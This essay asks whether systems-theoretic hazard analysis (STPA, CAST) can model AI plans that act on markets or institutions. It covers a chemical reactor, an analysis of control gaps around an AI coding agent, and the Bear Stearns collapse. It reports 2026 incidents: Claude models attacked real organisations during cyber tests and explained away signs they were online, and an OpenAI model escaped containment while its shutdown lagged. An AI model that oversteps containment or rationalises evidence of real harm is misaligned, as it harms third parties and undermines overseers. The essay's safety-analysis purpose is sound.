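# Can reviewers build a system model for AI plans that act on markets, institutions or ecosystems?

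## What systems-theoretic hazard analysis needs to know

Hazard analysis is the search for ways a system could do harm, carried out before anything goes wrong. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), for systems that combine machinery, software and people. Engineers in aviation, defence and car-making now use it widely. The analyst diagrams who controls what, what information each controller gets and each controller's model of what it controls, then checks the diagram for commands that could lead to a loss.

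The method might also help people who review plans made by AI systems. A reviewer here is the person or body that must approve, narrow, stage or refuse a plan it did not write. Someone reviewing a plan to run a chemical plant can walk round the plant, but it is much less clear where the diagram should stop, or whether anyone could draw it, when the plan is to move a market, change an institution or alter an ecosystem. The answer depends on what an analyst has to know before the method can work.

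### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that the traditional approach to preventing accidents misses a growing class of them, in which every part does what its designers specified. Engineers have long treated an accident as a chain of failures, which they try to prevent by making parts more reliable or by putting barriers between one failure and the next. In the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, however, the landing legs and the software both met their specifications. The legs gave off spurious signals as they unfolded, which was normal for legs of that kind. The landing program was written to treat such signals as touchdown, so it shut off the engines during the descent and the spacecraft crashed.

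A fuller example is the 2014 reactor explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, which happened while operators were restarting the reactor after a change of catalyst. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the sequence. The operators warmed the reactor with ethylbenzene, a liquid that reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst and formed gas. The liquid in a connected vessel then rose above its maximum level. An automatic protection system closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas, because liquid must not enter a flare. This also blocked the gas's way out, and the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it. No physical safeguard failed before the reactor burst, and the protection system worked as designed.

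Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its parts. Nobody can tell whether a plant is safe by inspecting one valve, because safety also depends on the rest of the plant. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson's account of accidents, therefore treats safety as a problem of control. People set limits on how a system may behave, such as a maximum pressure, and an accident happens when the controls do not keep the system within those limits. A broken part can cause this, but so can a missing sensor or a manager who rewards speed. Analysts apply this idea to possible future losses with STPA and to past losses with a companion method called CAST.

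### The four steps on a small reactor

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps, which a small chemical reactor can illustrate. (*STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* (Thomas) uses a similar example, in which a computer opens and closes the valves.) Suppose a vessel holds chemicals that give off heat and toxic gas as they react. A sensor measures the pressure, and an operator reads it in a control room. The operator can hold open a relief valve, which lets gas out through a scrubber, a tank of liquid that neutralises the gas.

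The analyst begins by identifying losses and hazards. A loss means losing anything that the people concerned are not willing to give up, which in this case means lives and the plant. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are at their worst. The reactor's two hazards are pressure greater than the vessel can bear and toxic gas escaping untreated. To define the system's states, the analyst must also draw the system boundary, which separates what the analysis models from what it treats as surroundings. Leveson and Thomas advise including whatever the designers have some control over. The vessel, the valve and the operator are therefore inside the boundary. The wind and the nearest town are outside it, although both affect how many people a leak would kill.

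The analyst next draws the control structure, a diagram of controllers, the actions each can take, what they act on and the feedback they receive. A controller is a person, organisation or machine that acts to keep a process within limits. In this diagram, the operator is above the vessel. An arrow labelled "hold relief valve open" points down to the vessel, and another labelled "pressure" points back up. The analyst also notes the operator's process model, which is what the operator believes about the reactor's state and how it works, such as what the pressure is and whether the scrubber is full. A plant manager, who writes the instructions and reads the logs, is above the operator, and a regulator, who inspects the plant, is above the manager.

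In the third step, the analyst checks whether each control action could be unsafe. An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard when a controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it, or stops it too soon or too late. Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete. For each unsafe control action, the analyst then writes a rule for the controller that would prevent it.

| How the action is unsafe | Instance in the reactor | Rule that follows |
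|---|---|---|
| The controller withholds it | The operator does not open the valve while the pressure is above the limit | Open the valve whenever the pressure is above the limit |
| The controller gives it | The operator opens the valve while the scrubber is empty, and toxic gas escapes | Do not open the valve while the scrubber is empty |
| The controller mistimes it | The operator opens the valve so late that gas is already forming faster than the valve can release it | Open the valve within a set time of the pressure passing the limit |
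| The controller stops it too soon or too late | The operator lets the valve close while the pressure is still above the limit | Hold the valve open until the pressure is below the limit |

Two of these rules conflict if the pressure passes the limit while the scrubber is empty, because one requires the operator to open the valve and the other forbids it. At Moerdijk, keeping liquid out of the flare conflicted in the same way with letting gas out of the reactor. Such a conflict is easy to fix while the design is still on paper. The designers of the small reactor, for example, can make it impossible to start a batch with an empty scrubber.

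Last, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how things could go wrong in practice. For example, the operator might leave the valve shut while the pressure is too high because residue has blocked the pipe to the sensor, so the reading doesn't change and the operator believes all is well. Or the reading may be right, but the operator may take it for an ordinary fluctuation during start-up, as the operators at Moerdijk did. The analyst also needs scenarios in which the operator does the right thing but it has no effect, for instance because the valve sticks. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal way to write scenarios, partly to help beginners, who can get stuck at this step, and partly so that reviewers can check a set of scenarios for gaps.

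There is some evidence that this work is worth the effort. Leveson reports a comparison at a fertiliser plant between STPA and HAZOP, an older method in which a team goes through possible deviations from normal operation. The HAZOP team produced 436 recommended actions before the plant opened but missed a flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team less than half the size, with less than half the time and no knowledge of the fire, found the flaw. The comparison covers only one plant, and Leveson, who invented STPA, says that very few scientific comparisons exist. Nobody disputed the extent of the system, either, and both teams could study the same design documents and agree on what they were analysing.

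### Five conditions

Leveson's 2011 book lists four things anyone needs to control a process: a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of it, and a way to observe its state. An analyst studying how control could fail needs something slightly different. The method, as the book and the handbook describe it, relies on five conditions, though neither sets them out as a list.

1. A defensible boundary. The analyst can say why everything outside the line may count as surroundings. The wind matters a great deal if gas escapes, but the wind does not change direction because an operator has opened a valve. The analyst can assume the worst wind and leave it at that.
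2. Known controllers. The analyst can name everyone who acts on the process and say what they can do. The reactor has an operator, a manager and a regulator.
3. Timely feedback. News of an action's effects reaches the controller while there is still time to act. Leveson points out that delay can enter at several places: the valve may respond late, the process may respond late to the valve, and the sensor may take readings only at intervals. In the reactor the pressure builds over minutes and the sensor takes a reading every second.
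4. Known process models. The analyst can find out what each controller believes. For the reactor that means reading the instructions and talking to the operator.
5. A structure that holds while the plan runs. The valve, the sensor, the operator and the chemistry are the same at the end of a batch as at the start. Over years this is less safe to assume. Equipment wears out, people take short cuts, and towns tend to grow towards chemical plants, which is why Leveson wants managers to keep checking the assumptions behind a design.

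A system can meet these conditions and still be dangerous. Moerdijk looked as well bounded as the small reactor, but it had too few temperature sensors to detect hot spots, and its operators and designers believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. An analyst could have found these faults by counting the sensors, asking the operators what they believed and comparing the new catalyst with the old one. STPA is designed to expose such faults, but it is hard to apply when the analyst does not know whom to ask.

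Feedback is a partial exception. An analyst can show late feedback in the diagram, and finding it is useful. But if nobody can make the feedback faster, the controllers still cannot correct the system in time.

### Plans with no obvious edge

An open-ended plan is one whose effects pass through people, organisms or organisations that nobody can list in full beforehand and that may change in response. Suppose that an AI system proposes to lower a country's grain price by having the government buy grain abroad and sell it at home. All five conditions are then in doubt, though not equally. The boundary is the hardest to defend, because foreign governments lie outside the country but may react to the purchases, for instance by restricting exports. The analyst can name some of the controllers, such as a ministry and some large importers, but not the many farmers and traders who are also controllers.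 Feedback on the price arrives daily, but feedback on planting arrives only with the next harvest. Traders don't disclose their beliefs about the market, which will soon include beliefs about the plan. The structure is also likely to change, because farmers who expect low prices can switch to other crops, and new middlemen can appear who buy the cheap grain and sell it across the border.

STPA does not require a detailed model of the system being analysed, so the lack of one for a grain market is not a fair objection to the method. Leveson and Thomas stress that a control structure is not a simulation. It often contains people, for whom no executable model exists. An arrow from a regulator to a company means only that the regulator can give instructions, not that the company will obey them. They recommend starting from a rough concept, before anyone has made detailed design decisions, and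 adding to the diagram later. A control structure needs at least one controller, one control action and one controlled process.

The method also applies beyond machinery. Leveson's analysis of Moerdijk covers Shell's managers, who did not train the operators properly for the restart, and the Dutch inspectors, who mainly checked that the company had the right documents. The handbook counts law, insurance and self-interest as forms of control, and the 2011 book explicitly offers the approach for health care and finance.

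Still, the bare minimum is too little for an open-ended plan. A reviewer could meet it by drawing a ministry, an order to buy grain and a grain market, but this would leave out the exporters and farmers whose reactions determine whether the plan does harm. The four categories of unsafe control action may be complete, but they apply only to the actions in the diagram, so they do not help an analyst who has left out a controller.

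Some of the handbook's definitions also fit a market badly. Leveson and Thomas define a system as a set of components that act together towards a common goal, and they distinguish control, which involves purposeful decisions, from influence. Grain traders share no goal, and most influence the price without controlling it. In a footnote, Leveson and Thomas separate the systems theory behind STAMP from complexity theory, a later theory of adaptive behaviour in nature and social organisations. They hold that the older theory is enough for engineering, including the design of organisations. That may well be right, but a government that buys grain is not designing the grain market.

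*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses systems-theoretic hazard analysis to trace how people could lose control of AI systems. It considers a simple control loop and does not fully address systems with several AI agents or with no single controller.

The method might still work on open-ended plans, since a rough diagram might be enough if it included the parties whose responses matter. The five conditions are the test of whether anyone can draw such a diagram in each of the eight cases that follow.

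## An AI coding agent inside its developer's company

Of the eight cases, a company that builds AI should be the easiest to model, because it knows who works for it, writes their instructions, and can switch off its own models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs by itself once given a task. The concern was that the agent might contribute to a leak of the developer's secrets. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) then modelled the company around such an agent.

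Carlucci and colleagues based their imaginary company on what leading developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their safety rules, on Californian and European law, and on research on controlling AI. They wanted to know how the company's staff could lose control, meaning that staff could no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to the company's code and machinery in time to prevent serious harm. They did not estimate probabilities, because no catastrophe of this kind has happened and there is no agreed way to break one down into steps. The public documents contained enough detail for a plausible diagram, though the researchers had feared they would be too thin even for that.

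### Three controllers and a codebase

The STPA diagram has three controllers: a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer, and the agent itself. The codebase, the company's shared program code, sits at the bottom and is the only part that controls nothing else. The engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions, or shut down the running copy. The oversight team can also shut it down, or replace its output with an answer from a model the team trusts more. The agent writes code and runs commands.

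The analysis starts from six things the company could lose: its trade secrets, its ethical and safety standards, its reputation, its revenue, its legal standing, and human control over its own infrastructure and code. If the agent's work injured a member of the public, the injury would count in this analysis only as legal or reputational damage to the company.

The unsafe control action Carlucci and colleagues identify is a stop order from the oversight team that arrives after the agent has done harm. This can happen without any part failing, because the team may see the danger but have to wait for a slow approval, or the warning may sit in a queue. The public documents make both plausible. Where they give a figure, a person looks at a flagged session about half an hour after it ends, while some agents work for hours or even a day at a stretch. The automated monitors also check a session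 after it ends, so a colleague may approve the agent's code before the monitor's verdict arrives. STPA works well here because it led the analysts from a four-box diagram to a specific weakness in the timing of feedback, which a test of the AI model alone would not have revealed.

### Orders that nobody is named to give

Carlucci and colleagues also used STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a method related to STPA for finding gaps in a written description of how a system is meant to run. For each control action, they recorded who takes it, what it acts on and what feedback comes back, and wrote "absent" where the documents lacked this information. This produced about 50 gaps and questions. The documents describe monitors, access controls and code review in fair detail, but give much less detail on who decides what those controls should enforce.

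Four actions had no named owner:

- keeping the policy on what the agent may access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of AI, and writing the quarterly summaries
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California law requires the risk assessment, the summaries and the incident reports, so an outsider might reasonably expect to learn who is responsible for them. Carlucci and colleagues do not conclude that nobody does these things, because a real company may have an owner for each without saying so.

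They also found that authority is lopsided. A senior safety executive can widen a model's use by letting staff use it temporarily before its audit is complete, but they found nobody with a matching power to narrow its use. Their own table somewhat weakens this finding, since one row gives the same executive the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when deciding how far to scale up. The gap is therefore smaller than it sounds, but nobody has the power to pull back a model that is already in use, which is the power that would matter in an emergency.

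Analysts use a third method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), to test whether the structure holds while the agent is at work. They ask how ordinary variation in daily work could add up to harm even if every control works as designed. Over some months, staff might grant exceptions to the agent's permissions, delete alarms that never caught anything, and review a growing pile of code with the same number of people. Each step is reasonable but leaves less margin for error. An upgrade can reduce that margin overnight, because the agent changes while its monitors are still tuned to the old model. Reviewers also gradually come to judge the agent's new code partly against code it wrote earlier.

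This study doesn't show whether any of that happens, because FRAM is meant for observing how people work, and Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how people are supposed to work. They suggest that regulators ask for periodic figures, such as the time from alert to intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of permission exceptions. A confidential auditor would see the full data. This seems a sensible way to keep a diagram up to date, but it requires someone inside the company who can produce the figures.

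### Stopping at the company's edge

Carlucci and colleagues draw the system's boundary at the company and concede that this appears to understate the stakes. They count loss of life, or loss of human control over vital infrastructure, as a loss to society, a higher-level system that receives what the company produces. They argue that mixing the two levels would make the analysis "too diffuse to generate actionable requirements".

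This is a good practical reason, because a requirement needs somebody to carry it out. An analyst can require a company to name the person who may pause a model, but nobody could be given the same requirement for society as a whole. However, this reason is about making the analysis useful. It doesn't make the boundary defensible, because customers, rival companies and attackers, unlike the wind around the reactor, respond to what an AI developer does.

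For an agent that edits its developer's code, a system model that stops at the company's edge is probably adequate. Most of the agent's actions must pass through a limited number of points, such as code reviews and network connections, before they affect anyone outside, and the company can monitor those points. An open-ended plan is different because its purpose is to have effects outside the company. If a reviewer used the same boundary for a plan to lower the price of grain, the model would leave out the grain market and cover only how the company produced the plan.

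Barrett and colleagues set a narrower scope in their December 2025 paper. They studied a human controller in charge of a system that contains AI, and only while that system is in operation. They left for later work systems with several AI agents or no single controller, systems that people and AI control jointly, and AI that improves itself or alters its own training. They also set aside the managers and regulators above the controller, and harm that arises when separate AI systems affect one another. Carlucci and colleagues have since added some of the management, but their STPA diagram still has only one agent and always has somebody in charge. A plan to move a market would involve more than one agent and would not always have somebody in charge.

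Barrett and colleagues suggest that if no effective control structure can exist for a system, trying to draw one may show its designers that they should not build it. This would help a reviewer faced with such a plan, because a missing controller in the drawing could be grounds for refusal. But a controller can also be missing because the analyst lacked information, as may well be the case for the actions without an owner, so the reviewer would need to ask the company before refusing the plan.

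### Would another analyst draw the same diagram?

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for methods that depend on judgement. They argue that the methods make these judgements open to audit and were never meant to remove them.

Their own paper allows a small test of this, because it contains two structures that the same team drew from much the same public material. The STPA diagram has three controllers and the STECA table has fifteen. Much of the difference is deliberate, since they kept the diagram coarse so that people could read it, but it still affects what an analyst would find. In the diagram, the oversight team can order the agent killed, so an analyst would naturally worry about whether the order will come in time. The table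 names nobody to pause or restrict a model, and no row lists an order to kill a running copy. An analyst who had only the diagram would probably never ask whether anyone had the authority to stop the agent.

The defence holds up in this case. Both structures are published, with each unsafe action linked to its hazards and each type of scenario linked to the actions it could cause, so a reader can compare them and find the discrepancy. A reader can also find the row that weakens the finding about narrowing a model's use.

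Auditing works less well for things nobody wrote down. An auditor can question every box in a diagram but needs another source of knowledge to notice that a box is missing. The "absent" entries help only where the documents mention an action but not its owner. All fifteen controllers are inside the company, and there is no blank row for an outside contractor.

The obvious check would be to have two teams draw the structure separately and compare results, but Carlucci and colleagues did not try this. They used a language model to produce about 250 loss scenarios and another copy of it to sort them into a few dozen general types, and they warn that this may have skewed what they considered. If both teams used the same model, they might miss the same things, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

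### Tests that reached the real internet

Real incidents soon bore out the worry about a missing outside contractor. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In September it added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In the tests, a model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected, and they attacked real systems. The same outside partner had built all the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) places the error inside a third party's test environment, and TechSpot, a technology news site, reported a misunderstanding between Anthropic and another party.

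The system boundary here was the edge of the simulation. As long as the simulation was isolated, nothing the model did could reach a real organisation, so an analyst could leave real organisations out of the diagram. The rest of the safety argument depended on that isolation, including the decision to run the models without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public versions.

Carlucci and colleagues modelled a coding agent at work, not a security test, so these incidents do not refute their findings. But the incidents are evidence against a general rule of ending the system model at the company's edge. The partner was outside the company, yet its settings determined whether the AI model was contained. Leveson and Thomas's advice to include whatever the designers have some control over would have worked better, because Anthropic had some control over the partner. Anthropic has since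 set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without those safeguards. Adding the partner to the diagram would have taken one more box and a question about who checks the connection.

Feedback was also slow. Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, from January, until August. An earlier search of roughly 141,000 records of test runs had missed it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, long after the runs had finished, and found no further case as serious.

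The incidents also showed that an AI's process model can be hard to determine. An analyst can learn a human operator's beliefs by asking, and in July Anthropic took a similar approach to Claude. The models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation, so the company concluded that they had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. By September, after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity, it had revised that conclusion. It now judged that the models had tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet, and had pursued their task recklessly. It also regretted having made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own account of them. One of the models had correctly recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise allowed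 the attack.

Even the developer of an AI controller, with the full record and the ability to replay events, may at first misjudge what the AI believed and remain unsure later. An outside reviewer would have much less evidence. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with access to records and staff. Most reviewers of a plan could not expect that much access.

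### A stop order that arrives in time

OpenAI had a different failure on 20 September 2026, when a model under test that should have been offline gained limited access to the internet. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have shut down automatically, but it continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, took the incident as a sign that the security improvements OpenAI had made since July were insufficient.

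Carlucci and colleagues had described this kind of late stop order a few months earlier, although they emphasised delays in two other places. Here the warning arrived and a person saw it quickly, but the link that should have carried the order to the machines failed. Their longer list of scenarios includes a broken link of this kind.

In November OpenAI announced a repair. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research work with AI models and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system goes down, so a failure like September's should now halt the run instead of letting it continue. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, sets out the company's safeguards at each stage, from research through staff use to public release.

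The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to stop the model. If the alert and acknowledgement had come when they did in September, and staff had immediately decided to halt, the model would have stopped in under 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Almost all of those 19 minutes would have been spent noticing the problem. OpenAI had already set a limit in August on how long the decision can take. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If both measures work, they limit the time between an alert and a halt to about half an hour, but they don't limit how long a problem can go unnoticed.

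For the coding agent, this goes a long way towards meeting the condition of timely feedback and action, because OpenAI controls the computing on which its models run and can order them to stop without outside agreement. But a halt cannot call back what a model has already sent. Carlucci and colleagues list a scenario in which other automated systems have picked up the harmful output before the order arrives. Inside a company, staff can often trace that output and undo the change, but if a model had spent the morning placing orders for grain, the sellers would already have their contracts.

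## A bank's collapse reconstructed as a control failure

A bank is harder to model than an AI developer, which can at least list its own staff, because a bank depends on outside lenders who can withdraw their money overnight. In *Engineering Financial Safety*, Spencer (2012) tried to model Bear Stearns, an American investment bank that ran out of cash in a single week in March 2008. Melissa Spencer had been a technology consultant in finance during the crisis, and wrote this as a master's thesis at MIT under Leveson's supervision. Bear's executives had likened the collapse to an act of God, which Spencer thought was a dangerous way to talk about a system that people had built and ran.

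She used CAST, STPA's companion method for past losses. The analyst first identifies the hazards, the limits that would have kept the system out of them, and the control structure at the time, then builds a timeline of the events closest to the loss. The analyst then moves up to the managers and regulators, asking what each was responsible for, what they did, and what beliefs made their actions seem sensible. The aim is to explain the loss without looking for a culprit or a single root cause. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare slides, also lists hindsight bias as a trap.

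### The week the lenders left

Bear Stearns was the smallest of Wall Street's five large investment banks and one of the biggest firms turning mortgages into securities. It borrowed heavily in the repo market, where a borrower hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back, usually the next day. Its main regulator was the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An audit by the SEC's Office of Inspector General, *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), reports that the bank's assets were about 33 times its capital, so a fall of about 3% in their value would wipe out the capital.

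On Monday 10 March, the rating agency Moody's downgraded 15 mortgage securities that Bear Stearns had issued. *March 2008*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, describes what followed. Some headlines shortened the news to a downgrade of the bank itself. On Tuesday Goldman Sachs refused to accept Bear as the other party to a routine $5 million trade. Goldman reversed the decision the next morning, but news of the refusal had already spread. By Thursday some lenders would not lend to Bear even with US government bonds as collateral. Its liquidity, the cash it held and assets it could quickly turn into cash, had fallen by $16 billion in four days.

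That evening Bear told the SEC that it could not operate normally on Friday. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent Bear $12.9 billion, and over the weekend JP Morgan agreed, with the Fed's support, to buy Bear for $2 a share, a price later raised to $10.

### A balance sheet in place of a reactor

Spencer identified four hazards. The bank might be unable to pay its debts as they came due, or might owe more than it owned. The market might be unable to value a security or judge the bank's creditworthiness. She turned each hazard into a safety constraint, such as that the bank must be able to pay its debts on time.

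The bank's constraints were harder to write than a rule that aircraft must keep apart, which nobody objects to. A rule that a bank must be able to repay all its debts at all times would stop it from making a profit. Spencer therefore looked for limits that left the bank free to take risks, and assumed that a market can regulate itself as long as everyone has the information they need. She meant this to keep politics out of the analysis, but it is still a view about what a financial system is for, and an analyst with another view would have written different constraints.

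The bank's balance sheet, the record of what it owns and owes, is at the bottom of her control structure. The bank's three business units are above the balance sheet, and the chief executive, an executive committee and the shareholders are higher up. The diagram also includes the bank's lenders, clients and trading partners, and three federal bodies: the SEC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury.

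Drawing this led Spencer to her best observation, that nobody at Bear could act on the balance sheet directly. A trader could offer to borrow money or sell a bond, but nothing changed until somebody outside the bank agreed. The bank's trading partners and lenders had direct control of its finances.

### When the gauge is also the valve

In the reactor, the pressure sensor and the relief valve are separate, so a high reading doesn't stop the valve from opening. Bear relied on the market for both jobs. It learned how healthy it looked from the prices and loan terms that others offered, and it needed those same people to buy from it or lend to it. Once they saw the bank was in trouble, they were less willing to do either.

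Spencer's analysis gives each party's mistaken beliefs and the information it lacked:

| Party | What it believed | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns | House prices would not fall, some assets would always serve as collateral, and it could reduce its debts in an orderly way | Prompt prices for its assets, and warning that lenders were about to leave |
| Lenders and trading partners | They understood the securities they dealt in, and conditions would not change suddenly | A recent balance sheet, Bear's trading strategies, and credit ratings that the banks had not paid for |
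| Federal regulators | Banks would regulate themselves to stay competitive, and one failure would not spread | An understanding of how firms depended on one another |

A loss of funding could then lead to further losses of funding. A bank that finds it harder to borrow must sell assets to pay its debts. The sales push down the price of those assets, which makes the bank's other assets look less valuable. Lenders begin to suspect that the bank is insolvent, so borrowing gets harder still. Heavy debt speeds this up, because the bank must also repay the money it borrowed to buy the assets. The falling prices also hurt other banks that own similar assets, even if they have never done business with the first one.

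The regulators' attempts to help became part of the same loop. On Tuesday of that week, the Federal Reserve announced that it would lend to investment banks, starting more than two weeks later. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reports that many investors thought this was aimed at Bear and worried that the help would come too late. When the emergency loan arrived on Friday, investors took it as a sign that the bank was finished.

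Spencer includes both events in her timeline but not in her list of the regulators' unsafe decisions. Under STPA's categories, the announcement would have counted as a mistimed action. *Don't Call It a Failure*, a law article on systemic risk, argues that regulation is part of the financial system and a source of its complexity. The events of that week support this view.

### Three assumptions

Spencer's closing chapter is candid about what she had to assume in order to apply CAST to a social system.

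Spencer assumed that the balance sheet could stand in for a physical process, because the equation "assets = liabilities + equity" obeys fixed laws. But accountants define equity as assets minus liabilities, so the equation holds for every bank, including a bankrupt one. A bank's survival depends on how much its assets are worth and how quickly it can sell them, and both depend on what other people think. Spencer recognises this when she compares the bank to a sealed envelope that may contain a winning lottery ticket, whose price changes with each rumour although its contents stay the same. Unlike a dam, a sound bank can fail because people believe it will. SEC staff inspected Bear's liquidity in the week before the run and found "no significant issues".

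Spencer also treated the whole bank as one controller and all the federal regulators as another, because she knew their workings only from public sources. She thought this did no harm in a first attempt, but other evidence suggests that it did. Different parts of the bank were planning on different assumptions, so it is hard to say what "Bear Stearns" believed. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that Bear reported its risks to the SEC using its risk managers' models, while its traders apparently relied on their own. In November 2006 the bank was also working with a 60-day stress test that did not assume lenders would always accept its collateral, yet its former treasurer told the official inquiry that he had never worried about losing repo loans until the final week.

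Grouping the regulators together hides a similar problem, because the diagram can't show how information passed between them. Spencer says that poor coordination between regulators was a flaw and recommends a single oversight body. On the Wednesday of the run, a Federal Reserve official asked the SEC about Bear and came away with the message that Bear's capital position was "fine". A more detailed diagram would have shown that the Federal Reserve depended on the SEC's assessment.

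Spencer's third assumption was that the market could count as a controller, although no single person or firm sets prices. The market doesn't meet Leveson and Thomas's definition of a controller, because control requires purposeful decisions. She concedes that the market is really a combined sensor and actuator (the part that carries out a command), and asks how other analysts should handle such cases.

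One answer is to split the market into individual lenders. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission names several, each with its own policy. In October 2007 Federated Investors stopped making unsecured loans to Bear but kept lending against collateral. Fidelity limited its total lending to Bear and shortened its loans, and State Street would lend only overnight. Each firm was making purposeful decisions, so an analyst could have drawn each one as a controller.

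### CAST and the official inquiry

Spencer compared her results with the Commission's chapter on Bear. The Commission blamed risky mortgage assets, reliance on short-term funding and high leverage, and attributed all three to weak governance and risk management. It also criticised the bank's pay system and the SEC's supervision. Spencer complains that the chapter reads like a novel and that the Commission was looking for villains. For example, the chapter reports executives' large pay packages without explaining how pay contributed to the collapse.

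CAST does best on this point. Spencer traced how news of gains and losses reached the traders. They could claim a gain at once, but news of a loss had to pass down from the shareholders through the executive committee, the chief executive and the head of the business unit, and might never reach the trader who had caused it. This suggests a specific repair, making pay respond to losses as well as gains. But the Commission also gave a mechanism, concluding that Bear paid people largely according to the return on equity, which encouraged them to borrow more and think short-term.

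Spencer also used CAST to develop recommendations, including that regulators should require every bank to plan for the failure of any type of funding, whatever the cause. She criticizes the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission for reaching conclusions that are hard to turn into recommendations. That is a little unfair, because the Commission explains that Congress didn't ask it for any. It compared its work to the National Transportation Safety Board's investigations of plane crashes, which Spencer mentions as a possible model for investigating financial crises.

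Spencer's claim that CAST is more objective is weaker. She chose the assumptions, and she counts the belief that house prices could not fall as a flaw because they fell. According to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), a Federal Depository Library Program notice to libraries, the Commission's full report contains 126 pages of dissenting views. Spencer worked alone, so nobody knows whether a second CAST analyst would have disagreed with her.

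She says her conclusions are not especially new, because so many people had already written about the crisis. She used CAST to organise known facts and explain how some of them fitted together. This is useful, but a much smaller achievement than finding a danger that everyone else had missed.

### What an analyst could have drawn in 2006

Spencer writes that the same principles can be used to look forward and design safer financial systems. Her thesis doesn't test this, because she already knew the outcome when she chose what to include in her diagram. Bear is at the centre because it failed. An analyst in 2006 would have had to consider all five investment banks, as well as the hedge funds and mortgage lenders, without knowing which would matter.

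Even so, much of the diagram was available. The SEC had supervised Bear since November 2005 under a voluntary programme. Bear could have named its lenders, its clients and JP Morgan, which handled the daily settlement of its repo loans. The SEC Office of Inspector General points out that two expert reports from 1999, after the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, had linked heavy debt to funding trouble. SEC staff also knew that Bear's holdings of mortgage securities were growing and had at times exceeded the bank's own limits.

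An analyst using STPA in 2006 could have identified the hazard that destroyed Bear, the loss of secured loans. The SEC's test required a bank to survive for a year without unsecured borrowing, but it assumed that lenders would still lend against good collateral. The SEC later said that no regulatory model had included the possibility that they would not. STPA requires an analyst who draws an arrow labelled "lend overnight against collateral" to ask what happens if the lender withholds the loan, however unlikely that seems. Bear's planners had come close to asking this by November 2006, when they began looking for lenders who would commit in advance.

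An STPA analysis might not have changed anything. It can show that a regulator isn't using its power, but somebody still has to persuade the regulator to use it. The Inspector General found that SEC staff had discussed many of the relevant risks without pressing Bear to reduce them. There was no record that they had discussed with the bank what would happen if the mortgage market froze while the mortgages themselves went bad. A senior adviser at the SEC told the official inquiry that he had asked the head of the programme why the agency couldn't make the banks reduce risk. By his account, the head replied that it was not the SEC's job to tell banks how to run their companies.

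Even a good diagram from 2006 would have needed frequent redrawing, because other parts of the system did not yet exist or later changed. The Federal Reserve created its lending programme during the run, under an emergency power that it had not used since the Great Depression. During 2007 Bear replaced much of its unsecured borrowing with repo loans, so the repo lending that failed in 2008 had supplied less of the bank's funding in 2006. In September 2008 the SEC ended its voluntary programme, as CBS News reported, and the Federal Reserve approved applications from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to come under its supervision.

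In *Forecasting failure*, Friedl (2016) goes further than Spencer and argues that analysts could have predicted the fall of Countrywide Financial, a large American mortgage lender. Friedl used public data and system dynamics, a way of modelling feedback over time. But Friedl, too, did the analysis years afterwards, knowing which lender to study.

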